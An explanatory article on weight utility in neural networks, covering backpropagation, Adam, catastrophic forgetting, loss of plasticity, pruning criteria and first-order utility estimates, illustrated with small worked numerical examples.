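# Weight utility in neural networks and its use to protect weights during learning

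## Losses, gradients and what goes wrong when training continues

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from data. A weight's utility is roughly how much worse the network performs when that weight is set to zero. Researchers first used utility to choose which weights to delete from trained networks, and later also to choose which weights to protect while a network keeps learning. Both uses build on ordinary training methods, and protecting weights is a response to two ways those methods fail when training continues.

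### Weights, layers and the loss

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) liken weights to "knobs" that define what output a machine gives for each input. Most networks arrange the computation in layers of units. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer below, multiplies each by its own weight for that connection, and adds up the products (usually with one more adjustable constant, the bias). It then passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. The result is the unit's activation, and the next layer takes the activations as its input. In the notation of Elsayed and Mahmood (2024), in *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, which leaves out the bias, the sum for unit i is

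aᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ

where hⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer below and Wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection between the two. Running an input through all the layers to the final output is a forward pass.

A training sample is an input together with its correct answer. The loss on a sample is a number that measures how far the network's output is from that answer. It is often the squared error when the answer is a number, and usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class when the answer is a class. The loss over a dataset is the average of the losses on its samples, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that average.

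*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) introduces networks through logistic classification, where the model's probability for the label "1" is p = σ(wx + b). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With no bias, w = 1 and x = 1, p is 0.731. If the correct label is 1, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If p were 0.99, the loss would be 0.01.

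### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the one-weight model, the gradient is −(1 − p)x, or −0.269, so a tiny increase in w lowers the loss by about 0.27 times the increase.

One could estimate the gradient by nudging each weight in turn and running the network again, at the price of at least one extra forward pass per weight. Backpropagation gets the whole list in one sweep. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, and at each unit it computes one number: the rate at which the loss changes with that unit's weighted sum, ∂L/∂aᵢ. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only by multiplying hⱼ on its way into aᵢ, so the chain rule gives

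∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂aᵢ) · hⱼ

The forward pass has already produced hⱼ. To compute the number for a unit one layer down, the algorithm multiplies the number for each unit above by the connecting weight, adds the products, and multiplies the total by the slope of the lower unit's activation function. All the weights leading into a unit reuse that unit's number, so the algorithm doesn't have to trace each weight's effect separately.

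According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a backward sweep of this kind typically takes two or three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. In its timings of a function with 50 variables, nudging took about 29 times as long as a single evaluation, and the reverse sweep about twice as long. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) uses the usual name for the general result, the cheap gradient principle: the ratio of computation has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The backward sweep does need more memory, since the computer has to store the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, or else recompute them.

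### Stochastic gradient descent and Adam

Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

w ← w − α g

Here g is the gradient and α is the step size, or learning rate. With α = 0.1, the weight in the example goes from 1 to 1.027 and the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.306. Computing the exact gradient of the average loss would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses a noisy estimate, the gradient on one sample or a small random batch.

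Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, gives each weight its own effective step size. It keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

Both start at zero, which biases them towards zero early in training, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages, the update is

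w ← w − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Adam is still among the most common optimizers in deep learning, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025). Kingma and Ba suggest α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the last of which mostly prevents division by zero. The denominator of Adam's update is a running root mean square of the gradient, so the gradient's overall scale cancels. On the first step m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so the weight moves by almost exactly 0.001 whether its gradient is 0.269 or a thousand times smaller. A weight with small gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients, provided its gradients keep the same sign.

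### Second derivatives and the Taylor expansion

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights and nothing about how the slope changes further on. The second derivative supplies that: it is the rate at which the slope itself changes, or the curvature. Put together, the two predict the loss after a change δ in a single weight. This is the second-order Taylor expansion:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + L′(w) δ + ½ L″(w) δ²

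In the one-weight model the second derivative is p(1 − p)x², or 0.197. For a move of δ = 0.5, the second-order expansion predicts a loss of 0.203, and the true value is 0.201. For δ = 3, it predicts that the loss rises to 0.391, but the loss actually falls to 0.018. The expansion is accurate only for small moves, and over a long distance it can get even the direction of the change wrong. Deleting a large weight is a long move, so the expansion may misjudge its effect on the loss.

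A network with many weights has a second derivative for every pair of weights, which measures how the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. The Hessian matrix is the table of all these derivatives, so a network with N weights has a Hessian with N² entries. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla give a count of 6.5 million for a digit-recognition network of about 2,600 parameters, which they already considered enormous. For a language model with 1.3 billion weights, small by current standards, the count would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Practical methods therefore have to use a small part of the Hessian or a substitute for it.

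Le Cun and colleagues used second derivatives for pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network to make it smaller and faster, and sometimes more accurate on new data. Their procedure sets the chosen weights to zero and holds them there, so it works only if the network can do without them.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Most deployed networks are trained first and then used without further learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually train a language model on a large general dataset, fine-tune it on smaller ones, and freeze its weights before release. When substantial new data arrive, the most common strategy is to discard the network and train another from scratch on both old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars. Continuing to train the existing network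 would be much cheaper, but it tends to go wrong.

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Psychologists described it in 1989 in a small network that had learned to add one to single digits. After a single round of training on adding two, it could no longer add one correctly. The same thing happens in much larger networks. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a language model with 1.3 billion weights a sequence of 1,000 trivia facts, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. The model's score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

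The update rules above don't prevent this. Old and new samples share the same weights, but the gradient comes only from the new ones, so a step that lowers the loss on the new samples can raise the loss on the old ones by any amount. The obvious fix is replay, which keeps old samples in the training data so that the gradient reflects them too. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a two-million-parameter model on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When they added practice examples that the model itself had generated before each switch, the forgetting disappeared. So learning new tasks doesn't have to cause forgetting, at least while the network has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues also found that models already trained close to their storage capacity couldn't learn new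 material without overwriting the old, even with replay.

Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new things after long training. Unlike forgetting, it doesn't concern performance on old examples. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it by pairing up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of two-way tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The tasks don't get harder, so falling accuracy means that the network is learning less well. By the 2,000th task, networks that had reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks performed near or below the level of a linear network, which can only take weighted sums of its inputs. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a decline from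 89% to 77%.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in such networks had gone dormant or become near-copies of one another. The Adam optimizer made the problem worse. A penalty that keeps all weights small made it much milder, and they note that the problem may not appear at all with only a few tasks.

In streaming learning, as Elsayed and Mahmood describe it, the learner sees one input at a time, makes a prediction, receives the correct answer, and must learn from it immediately. It stores no data and gets no notice when the task changes. Its score is the quality of its predictions as it makes them. One example is Dohare and colleagues' Online Permuted MNIST problem. MNIST is a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and each task applies one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. The network sees each image once, in random order, and then a new shuffle begins without warning,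 for up to 800 tasks. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily.

This setting rules out most of the usual remedies. No old samples are stored for replay, and the learner isn't told when a task ends, so it can't use methods that require a computation at that point. The setting is usually motivated by robots and phones that learn on the device, and by privacy rules that forbid keeping the data.

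### Why it matters which weights change

Remedies that treat all weights alike tend to help with one failure but make something else worse. Smaller steps reduce forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that learning the new material then takes proportionally more steps. Restarting from random weights on every task restores plasticity but erases everything the network had learned. On a shuffled-digit stream, Elsayed and Mahmood found that Adam with such restarts eventually did much better than Adam without them.

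Decent evidence suggests that the damage is uneven across weights, so a remedy could be more selective. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of language models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. A model uses these weights to score how likely each of those words or word fragments is to come next. The new learning was in other weights. Raising Adam's ε for the output layer alone removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably, without harming the new task. This change shortens steps most for weights whose recent gradients are small.

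Lin and colleagues got a similar benefit by replacing one layer of their model with a table of a million memory slots and updating only the slots that the new fact used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. The drop on NaturalQuestions shrank from 89% to 11%, and the model learned at least as much. That result relies on an architecture designed for sparse updates, so it doesn't show that one can pick out the right weights in an ordinary network. The rare-token finding also suggests a risk in trying to do so, since weights that hardly matter for the current data may be the ones that earlier abilities depend on.

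Elsayed and Mahmood argue that preserving the useful weights and leaving the rest adaptable could address both failures. The network would keep old abilities in the preserved weights and learn new ones with the rest. To do this, a learning algorithm needs to measure how useful each weight is, with little enough computation to update the measure during training.

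## Utility as the loss increase when a weight is set to zero

Elsayed and Mahmood's measure of usefulness is a removal test. Elsayed and Mahmood take the loss that a network would have on a sample if one weight were zero and subtract the loss it actually has. They call the difference the weight's true utility. For the weight in row i and column j of layer l, on a sample Z, it is

Uₗᵢⱼ(Z) = L(W¬[l,i,j], Z) − L(W, Z)

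Here W is the full set of weights, and W¬[l,i,j] is the same set with that one weight set to zero. The other weights are not retrained.

A weight has positive utility if removing it raises the loss on the sample, zero utility if removing it makes no difference, and negative utility if removing it lowers the loss. Negative values are expected on single samples, since a weight that helps on most of the data can hurt on some. If a weight has negative utility over the whole training set, the network has not reached the lowest possible training loss, because removing that weight would lower it further.

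Every utility is an amount of loss, so a weight in the first layer can be compared directly with one in the last. Elsayed and Mahmood describe the measure as global and note that it gives a total ordering, a single ranking of all the weights in the network (ties aside). Computing the utilities exactly takes an extra forward pass for each weight.

The test goes back to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for units that a trained network could do without. They wanted smaller networks, and also networks whose behaviour people could describe with a few rules. They defined the relevance of unit i as

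ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

where E is the error on the training set. They worked with whole units but pointed out that the same procedure could apply to single connections. Karnin (1990), in *A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks*, took that step. Karnin's method estimates how sensitive the total error is to including or excluding each connection, sorts the connections by this number, and discards the bottom of the list. As Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe it, the comparison is between the error at the weight's final trained value and the error at zero. This is true utility measured on the training set, under another name.

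### An example with two weights

A model with two weights and no activation function can show how the measure behaves. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Suppose the input is x = (1, 2), the weights are w = (0.5, 1) and the correct answer is 3. The first weight contributes 0.5 to the prediction and the second contributes 2, so the model predicts 2.5, which is 0.5 too low.

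| Weights removed | Prediction | Loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.125 | – |
| w₁ | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| w₂ | 0.5 | 3.125 | 3.0 |
| Both | 0 | 4.5 | 4.375 |

The true utilities are 0.375 and 3.0. They add up to 3.375, but removing both weights costs 4.375. The extra 1 is an interaction between the two removals. To see where it comes from, write e for the shortfall (0.5) and c₁ and c₂ for the two contributions. Removing a weight with contribution c increases the shortfall from e to e + c, so the loss rises by ec + ½c². Removing both raises the loss by

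e(c₁ + c₂) + ½(c₁ + c₂)²

which is the sum of the two utilities plus c₁c₂, or 0.5 × 2 = 1. In this model, removing two contributions of the same sign always costs more than the separate utilities suggest, and removing two of opposite sign costs less.

### One sample, a dataset and the future

Suppose the correct answer for the same input were 2. The model would overshoot by 0.5, and its loss would again be 0.125. But setting w₁ to zero would make the prediction exactly right, so the utility of w₁ would be −0.125. The utility of w₂ would be 1.0.

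A weight's utility over a dataset, like the loss, is the average of its values on the individual samples. If the answers 3 and 2 are equally common for this input, w₁ has a utility of 0.125 over the dataset and w₂ has a utility of 2.0.

An average like this gives little weight to rare cases. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with four binary inputs to switch its output on when the first two inputs were on and, as an exception, when all four were off. One hidden unit learned the rule and the other the exception. They estimated the relevance of the rule unit at 1.49 and that of the exception unit at 0.17, averaged over 100 runs. Without the exception unit, the network can still give the correct output for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. Removing that unit is therefore reasonable for someone who wants a simpler network, but less so for someone trying to preserve what the network has learned,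 especially given the evidence that forgetting in language models falls heavily on rare tokens.

For protection, what matters is how useful a weight will be on data that haven't arrived yet. Elsayed and Mahmood (2023), in *Utility-based Perturbed Gradient Descent*, the preprint that preceded their 2024 paper, define this too. They average the utility from step t to step t + h and then let h grow without limit:

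Ūₜ = lim (h → ∞) of (Uₜ + Uₜ₊₁ + … + Uₜ₊ₕ) / (h + 1)

No learner can compute this at step t. The preprint instead uses a utility trace, which is an exponential moving average of the weight's utility over recent samples, in the hope "that the past resembles the future".

Taken literally, the definition gives a future utility of zero to a weight that is essential for the next million steps and useless afterwards, because a finite stretch of time contributes nothing to an infinite average. Stopping the average at a finite h avoids this, but the choice of h then partly determines which weights count as useful. Setting the decay rate of a trace involves a similar choice about how far back to look.

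### The utility of a whole unit

Elsayed and Mahmood apply the same test to features, by which they mean the outputs of units. The true utility of feature i in layer l is

uₗᵢ(Z) = L(W, Z | hₗᵢ = 0) − L(W, Z)

where hₗᵢ = 0 means that the unit's output is zero whatever its input. Apart from the change of data from a training set to one sample, this is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance. Zeroing a unit's output has the same effect on the loss as zeroing all its outgoing weights together, so feature utility is a case of joint removal, and in general it differs from the sum of the separate weight utilities.

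To show this, we can add a hidden unit to the example, between the inputs and the prediction. The weights w₁ and w₂ now lead into the unit, and an outgoing weight v = 1 leads from it to the prediction. The unit's activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The unit's sum is 2.5, so the prediction is still 2.5, and w₁ and w₂ keep their utilities of 0.375 and 3.0. Removing the unit lowers the prediction to 0, which gives the unit a feature utility of 4.375. The utility of v is also 4.375, because v is the unit's only outgoing weight.

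Elsayed and Mahmood prove that the utilities of the weights leading into a unit add up to the same total as the utilities of the weights leading out of it, a result they call conservation of utility. It applies to activation functions that give zero for an input of zero, such as the ReLU. The proof also assumes that weights don't interact in any layer except the last, and that derivatives beyond the second are zero. In the example, the incoming weights do interact, and the totals are 3.375 and 4.375. The theorem therefore holds for a simplified version of utility, but not for true utility in general.

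### Utility and weight magnitude

Ranking weights by magnitude, on the assumption that small weights matter least, takes much less computation. This gives the right order in the original two-weight model, but magnitude depends partly on a choice of scale that has no effect on what the network computes.

Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive number c also multiplies its output by c. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. With c = 10, the incoming weights in the example become 5 and 10, and the outgoing weight becomes 0.1. The hidden unit's output rises to 25, and the prediction is still 2.5.

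Rescaling doesn't change true utility either. A weight set to zero stays zero when multiplied by ten, so removing a weight and then rescaling gives the same network as rescaling and then removing it. The losses being compared therefore stay the same.

| Weight | True utility | Magnitude before | Magnitude after |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.375 | 0.5 | 5 |
| w₂ | 3.0 | 1 | 10 |
| v | 4.375 | 1 | 0.1 |

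After rescaling, v is by far the smallest weight, so pruning by magnitude would remove it first, even though the whole prediction passes through it. A suitable c can put v anywhere in the magnitude ranking, so comparing magnitudes across layers has no fixed meaning. Magnitude depends partly on the choice of scale, which doesn't affect what the network computes or a weight's true utility. Training with a penalty on large weights removes some of this freedom, because it favours the scale that minimizes the penalty, but it doesn't make magnitude a measure of usefulness.

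Mozer and Smolensky gave other reasons why large outgoing weights don't always make a unit important. The effects of its outgoing connections may cancel one another. The units it feeds may have only small outgoing weights themselves, or may be close to saturation, the flat part of their activation curve, where even a large input has little effect. The unit's activity may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it.

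They tested this on a network with four inputs, A to D, one hidden unit and one output. In the ten training patterns, A matched the output perfectly, so the network needed only A. B, C and D had correlations with the output of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The average weights to the hidden unit still followed the order of the correlations, at 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B and 0.83 for C. The relevance of A was 5.36 and that of C was 0.06, a ratio of about 90, while their weights differed by a factor of less than four.

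Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, later reported that magnitude-based methods often remove the wrong weights. Elsayed and Mahmood tracked a small network during training and found that the weights' ranking by magnitude was only weakly related to their ranking by true utility, and that the relation weakened over time.

### Redundant and cancelling weights

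True utility measures the effect of removing one weight while all the others stay in place, so it can miss a function that two weights share. If w₁ in the two-weight model is 2 instead of 0.5, both weights contribute 2, the prediction is 4, and the loss is 0.5. Removing either weight lowers the prediction to 2, which is as far below the correct answer of 3 as 4 is above it, so the loss stays the same. Each weight therefore has a utility of zero, but removing both raises the loss by 4.

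That case requires a prediction that overshoots, but the same thing can happen in a classifier that predicts correctly. Suppose the sum in a logistic model consists of two contributions of 10, and the correct label is 1. Removing one contribution raises the loss from almost zero to about 0.00005. Removing both lowers the predicted probability to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.69.

Weights that cancel cause the opposite mistake. Two weights with contributions of 5 and −5 have no effect as a pair, but removing just one shifts the prediction by 5. If the prediction was exact beforehand, each has a utility of 12.5, although removing both would not change the loss. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) criticises scoring weights one at a time because this treats them as independent and so overlooks removals that would balance out. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*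 (2022) looks for sets of weights to remove together. It has to use an approximation of the loss and a local search, since even 300 weights have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. Elsayed and Mahmood acknowledge that their measure assumes the other weights stay unchanged, and leave interactions to future work.

Pruning can handle redundancy by removing one weight or unit at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal. In the overshooting example, removing w₁ raises the utility of w₂ from 0 to 4. Mozer and Smolensky used this kind of procedure, with retraining between removals, on the task of telling eastbound from westbound trains by seven features. Two pairs of features were each enough to solve the task, but the trained network used nearly all seven features because six were partly correlated with the answer. When they pruned the inputs to two, a sufficient pair remained in all 100 runs. Removing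 inputs at random would have left such a pair 9.5% of the time.

Protection during learning is more vulnerable to this problem. A method that protects only high-scoring weights leaves both weights in a redundant pair free to change, so a single update can damage both. If the learner recomputes utility at every step, the score of one weight should rise as the other deteriorates, but only while samples that depend on the pair keep arriving.

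### Zero as the point of comparison

A weight that is at zero has zero utility, because removing it changes nothing. This is correct for pruning, but training may have brought the weight to zero for a good reason, such as its input being irrelevant. Suppose the original two-weight model has a third input, x₃ = 4, with a weight of 0. If later training moves this weight to 0.5, the prediction becomes 4.5 and the loss rises from 0.125 to 1.125, an increase that the weight's utility of zero does not reflect.

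True utility measures how much the loss increases when a weight changes from its current value to zero, which is exactly the change that deleting the weight makes. A learning step usually makes a small change, often in another direction, and this can increase the loss a lot even if deleting the weight would not.

Other points of comparison lead to different rankings. Mozer and Smolensky's remark about units with constant activity applies if x₂ equals 2 on every sample, because a bias of 2 could then replace w₂'s contribution. In that case, w₂ has a utility of 0 when compared with its average contribution, but 3.0 when compared with zero. Comparing a weight with an earlier value measures what training has added since then. If w₁ started at −0.5 and w₂ at 0.9, returning w₁ alone to its starting value would raise the loss by 1.0, while returning w₂ alone would raise it by only 0.12, which reverses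 the order given by the comparison with zero.

Zero does have practical advantages. The learner doesn't have to store any reference values, and zero is the only number that stays the same when weights are rescaled.

### Damage that retraining would repair

True utility measures the loss immediately after a weight is removed, before the rest of the network adapts. In the two-weight model, the prediction is exactly 3 if w₂ is raised to 1.5 after w₁ is deleted, or if w₁ is set to 3 after w₂ is deleted. The utilities of the two weights differ by a factor of eight, but retraining on this sample would bring the loss to zero in both cases.

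Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models to find out how much this matters for pruning. They use "oracle pruning" to mean removing whatever raises the training loss least. They removed different sets of filters (units in image networks that apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture), recorded the training loss, retrained each network and measured its final accuracy. They then compared the rankings by loss and by accuracy using Kendall's coefficient, which is −1 if a lower loss after pruning always goes with higher final accuracy and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They counted oracle pruning as valid only if the coefficient was below −0.2.

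A digit-recognition network with ten filters per layer was small enough to test every combination of filters to remove. When two filters were removed from a single layer, the coefficient was between −0.60 and −0.76, so the loss after pruning was a good guide to accuracy after retraining. It became a worse guide as more filters were removed. On three larger image networks, with half the filters removed and only a sample of the combinations tested, the coefficients were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19, too weak to be useful. On one of them, VGG19, 71% of the sampled choices were more accurate after retraining than the choice with the lowest loss before retraining.

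These results help to explain why pruning by magnitude, or even at random, often does as well as methods that try to minimise the loss increase. Feng and colleagues add that methods based on the loss still do better than pruning by magnitude if the network is not retrained afterwards.

These results are less informative about protecting weights. Feng and colleagues removed large groups of weights at once, so their figures don't separate the effect of retraining from that of interactions between weights. They also retrained to recover performance on the original task. In streaming learning, the next samples may come from a different task, and the learner has no stored data to retrain on. It then recovers old abilities only if the new data happen to require them, and even then, failing to protect a useful weight means spending time learning the same thing again.

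## The cost of exact utility and the gradient shortcut

Scoring the two weights in the example took three forward passes, one with both weights and one with each weight removed in turn. This works for a network of any size, but the computation grows so fast that hardly anyone uses it beyond small networks. Most methods instead estimate utility from the gradient, which training computes anyway.

### One forward pass per weight

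A forward pass gives the loss for one set of weights. Setting a weight to zero changes one unit's sum, and that change passes through the unit's activation function into the later layers, so in general the only way to find the new loss is to run the network again. Deleting a different weight has a different effect, so each weight needs its own forward pass. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) describes the exact method as evaluating M versions of the network, where M is the number of parameters.

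For their shuffled-digit stream, Elsayed and Mahmood use a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 300 and 150 units, and 10 outputs. Leaving out the biases, it has

784 × 300 + 300 × 150 + 150 × 10 = 281,700 weights

The stream contains a million samples, and the weights change after each one, so the learner would have to score every weight again each time. That would take about 2.8 × 10¹¹ extra forward passes, or about a month at 100,000 passes a second.

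Larger networks need more passes, and each pass takes longer. A pass through a network of this kind needs about one multiplication per weight, so scoring N weights on one sample takes about N² multiplications. TinyLLaVA-3.1B, the largest model in Feng and colleagues' pruning experiments, has about 3.1 billion weights. At a hundred passes a second, scoring them all on one sample would take about a year.

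### Savings that leave the scaling in place

The most obvious saving is to recompute only what a deletion changes. Deleting a first-layer weight in the digit network changes one of the 300 units above it. The computer can correct that unit's sum, update the 150 units in the next layer, and recompute the 10 outputs. This takes about 1,650 multiplications instead of 281,700, and the same method takes 11 for a second-layer weight.

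Summed over all the weights, partial recomputation reduces the work by a factor of about 200, but the work still equals about 1,400 full forward passes per sample. If both hidden layers were ten times wider, it would equal about 5,700 passes, so the work still grows faster than the network. Partial recomputation also helps much less in deep networks. With many layers of equal size, about half of the computation lies downstream of the average weight, so the work is only halved.

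Running many deletions in one batch takes less time because a graphics processor can do thousands of multiplications at once. The total number of multiplications stays the same, and the processor has to hold a separate set of activations for every deletion in the batch.

Scoring units instead of weights saves more computation. The digit network has 450 hidden units, so it needs 450 extra passes per sample. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky thought this required too much computation, since each unit needs a complete pass through the training set. They also noted that the procedure is harder to use when the training set isn't fixed or known in advance, as in streaming learning.

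*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) measured exact utility once for all 4,224 feature maps of the image network VGG-16. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image. With nearly 6,000 training photographs of birds, this single ranking took about 25 million forward passes. A streaming learner would need a new ranking after every update. Scoring units scales better than scoring weights, because doubling a network's width doubles its units but roughly quadruples its weights. However, the number of passes still grows with the network, and a unit's score doesn't show which of its incoming weights are useful.

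Engineers who test how networks withstand hardware faults have a similar problem. They flip a bit in a stored value, run the network and check for errors. According to *ISimDL* (2023), the computation needed for a complete test has grown more than tenfold every two years, so engineers test only a sample of the possible faults. *TreeFI* (2026) uses the stored values to help choose the sample, and needed between 6.4 and 17.9 times fewer weight faults than ordinary statistical sampling to reach nearly the same failure rates. Sampling works for these engineers because they want an overall rate, but protecting individual weights requires a score for each one.

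A learner could also score a different small group of weights on each sample, rotating through the whole network. Combined with partial recomputation, this is feasible for the digit network, where scoring about 280 weights per sample would take as much computation as 1.4 forward passes. Each weight would then get one exact score per 1,000 samples, or five per task if the task changes every 5,000 samples. An average of five scores would not be very reliable, and if the computation per sample is fixed, the wait between scores gets longer as the network grows.

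### Where researchers have computed it exactly

Segee and Carter (1991) zeroed each weight of small networks in turn to test whether pruning makes a network more fragile when a connection later fails. Reed and Marks report that it did not. Plots of the rise in error against the size of the deleted weight were essentially the same for unpruned networks and those pruned by Mozer and Smolensky's method. A unit's relevance was also a good predictor of the damage from deleting its largest weight. The variance of the weights leading into a unit was a good predictor of its relevance, which favours simple weight statistics more than Mozer and Smolensky's own experiment with four inputs did.

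Elsayed and Mahmood computed true utility at every training step for a 300-weight network with 5 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output. They used the results as a standard for testing estimates that take less computation.

Molchanov and colleagues (2019) computed the loss for every possible combination of deletions in one 16-filter layer of a small image network. When only a few filters were removed, the best combination was not significantly better than the one found by repeatedly removing the least harmful filter and rescoring the rest. So, at least in that layer, interactions between filters did little harm to a method that scores them one at a time.

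### First-order utility

Deleting a weight w changes it by −w. If the loss kept its current slope g all the way to zero, it would change by the slope times the distance:

L(weight set to zero) − L(current weights) ≈ −g w

Elsayed and Mahmood call this the first-order utility. It is the first term of the Taylor expansion from the first section, with δ = −w, and it leaves out the curvature.

In the two-weight model, the gradient for each weight is minus the shortfall times that weight's input. If the correct answer is 3, the shortfall is 0.5, so the gradients are −0.5 and −1. If the correct answer is 2, the prediction is 0.5 too high, so both gradients change sign.

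| Correct answer | Weight | Gradient | First-order utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | w₁ = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 3 | w₂ = 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | w₁ = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | w₂ = 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |

When the correct answer is 3, the estimates are too low but in the right order. When it is 2, the estimate for w₂ has the wrong sign, because the prediction of 2.5 is slightly too high. Reducing w₂ a little would help, as the gradient indicates, but deleting it lowers the prediction to 0.5, far below the correct answer.

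The formula in the previous section shows that removing a weight with contribution c raises the loss by ec + ½c², where e is the shortfall. First-order utility includes only the ec term, so it is off by ½c². This error grows with the size of the contribution, so it is largest for the weights that matter most.

In exchange, the estimate adds almost no computation to training. The backward pass already computes every gradient, so the estimate takes only one more multiplication per weight.

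Separate runs give the exact utility of each weight, while the backward sweep only approximates it. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains that the reverse is true for the gradient, which the backward sweep computes exactly. Nudging each variable in turn introduces an unavoidable error.

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also trade accuracy for less computation. They replace one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measure how the output changes. According to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), the exact version needs a separate run for every component and prompt, while the gradient version estimates all the effects from one backward pass. The gradient estimates can have large errors because the replacement is a finite step and the gradient misses the curvature along it.

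The estimate saves less computation when pruning a finished model, because the gradients have to be computed just for this purpose. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies computing and storing gradients as the main remaining obstacle to using such estimates in large models.

Like true utility, first-order utility also stays the same when a ReLU unit is rescaled. Multiplying a weight by ten divides its gradient by ten, so their product doesn't change. In the version of the example with a hidden unit, the outgoing weight v has a gradient of −1.25 and a first-order utility of 1.25. After the rescaling, v is 0.1 and its gradient is −12.5, so its utility is still 1.25.

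The estimates for w₁ and w₂ also sum to that number. The first-order utilities satisfy the conservation rule exactly, though the true utilities in this example did not, because a ReLU's output always equals its input times its slope. If the unit has no bias, the first-order utilities of its incoming weights and those of its outgoing weights therefore each sum to minus the unit's output times the rate at which the loss changes with that output.

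### Mozer and Smolensky's derivative

Mozer and Smolensky reached the same estimate by another route. They attached a coefficient αᵢ to each unit, which multiplies the unit's output on its way to the next layer:

oⱼ = f(Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ)

Here o is a unit's output and f its activation function. With αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and with αᵢ = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. The unit's relevance is then the error at αᵢ = 0 minus the error at αᵢ = 1. To avoid the extra pass, they took the derivative of the error at αᵢ = 1 and assumed that the slope stays the same down to 0:

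ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ

The coefficients always stay at 1, so the network doesn't need to contain them. They are a notational device that lets the backward pass compute all the relevances together. For the hidden unit in the example, the estimate is 1.25, while the true value is 4.375.

Mozer and Smolensky noted that the same method works for single connections. If a coefficient α multiplies a weight w, the derivative with respect to α is w times the ordinary gradient, which gives first-order utility again. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) used this to prune networks before training. It attached a coefficient to every connection, computed all the derivatives on a single batch of about a hundred images, and kept the connections whose derivatives were largest in magnitude.

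### Why they changed the error function

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks on squared error but measured relevance with a linear error, the sum of the absolute differences between outputs and targets. The slope of the squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so it shrinks to zero as the outputs approach their targets.

Suppose the correct answer in the two-weight model is 2.51, just above the prediction of 2.5. Deleting w₂ would raise the squared loss by 2.02, but the first-order utility of w₂ is only 0.02. The slope of the linear error is the same however small the error is, so the first-order estimate for w₂ is 2.0, which equals the true increase in linear error.

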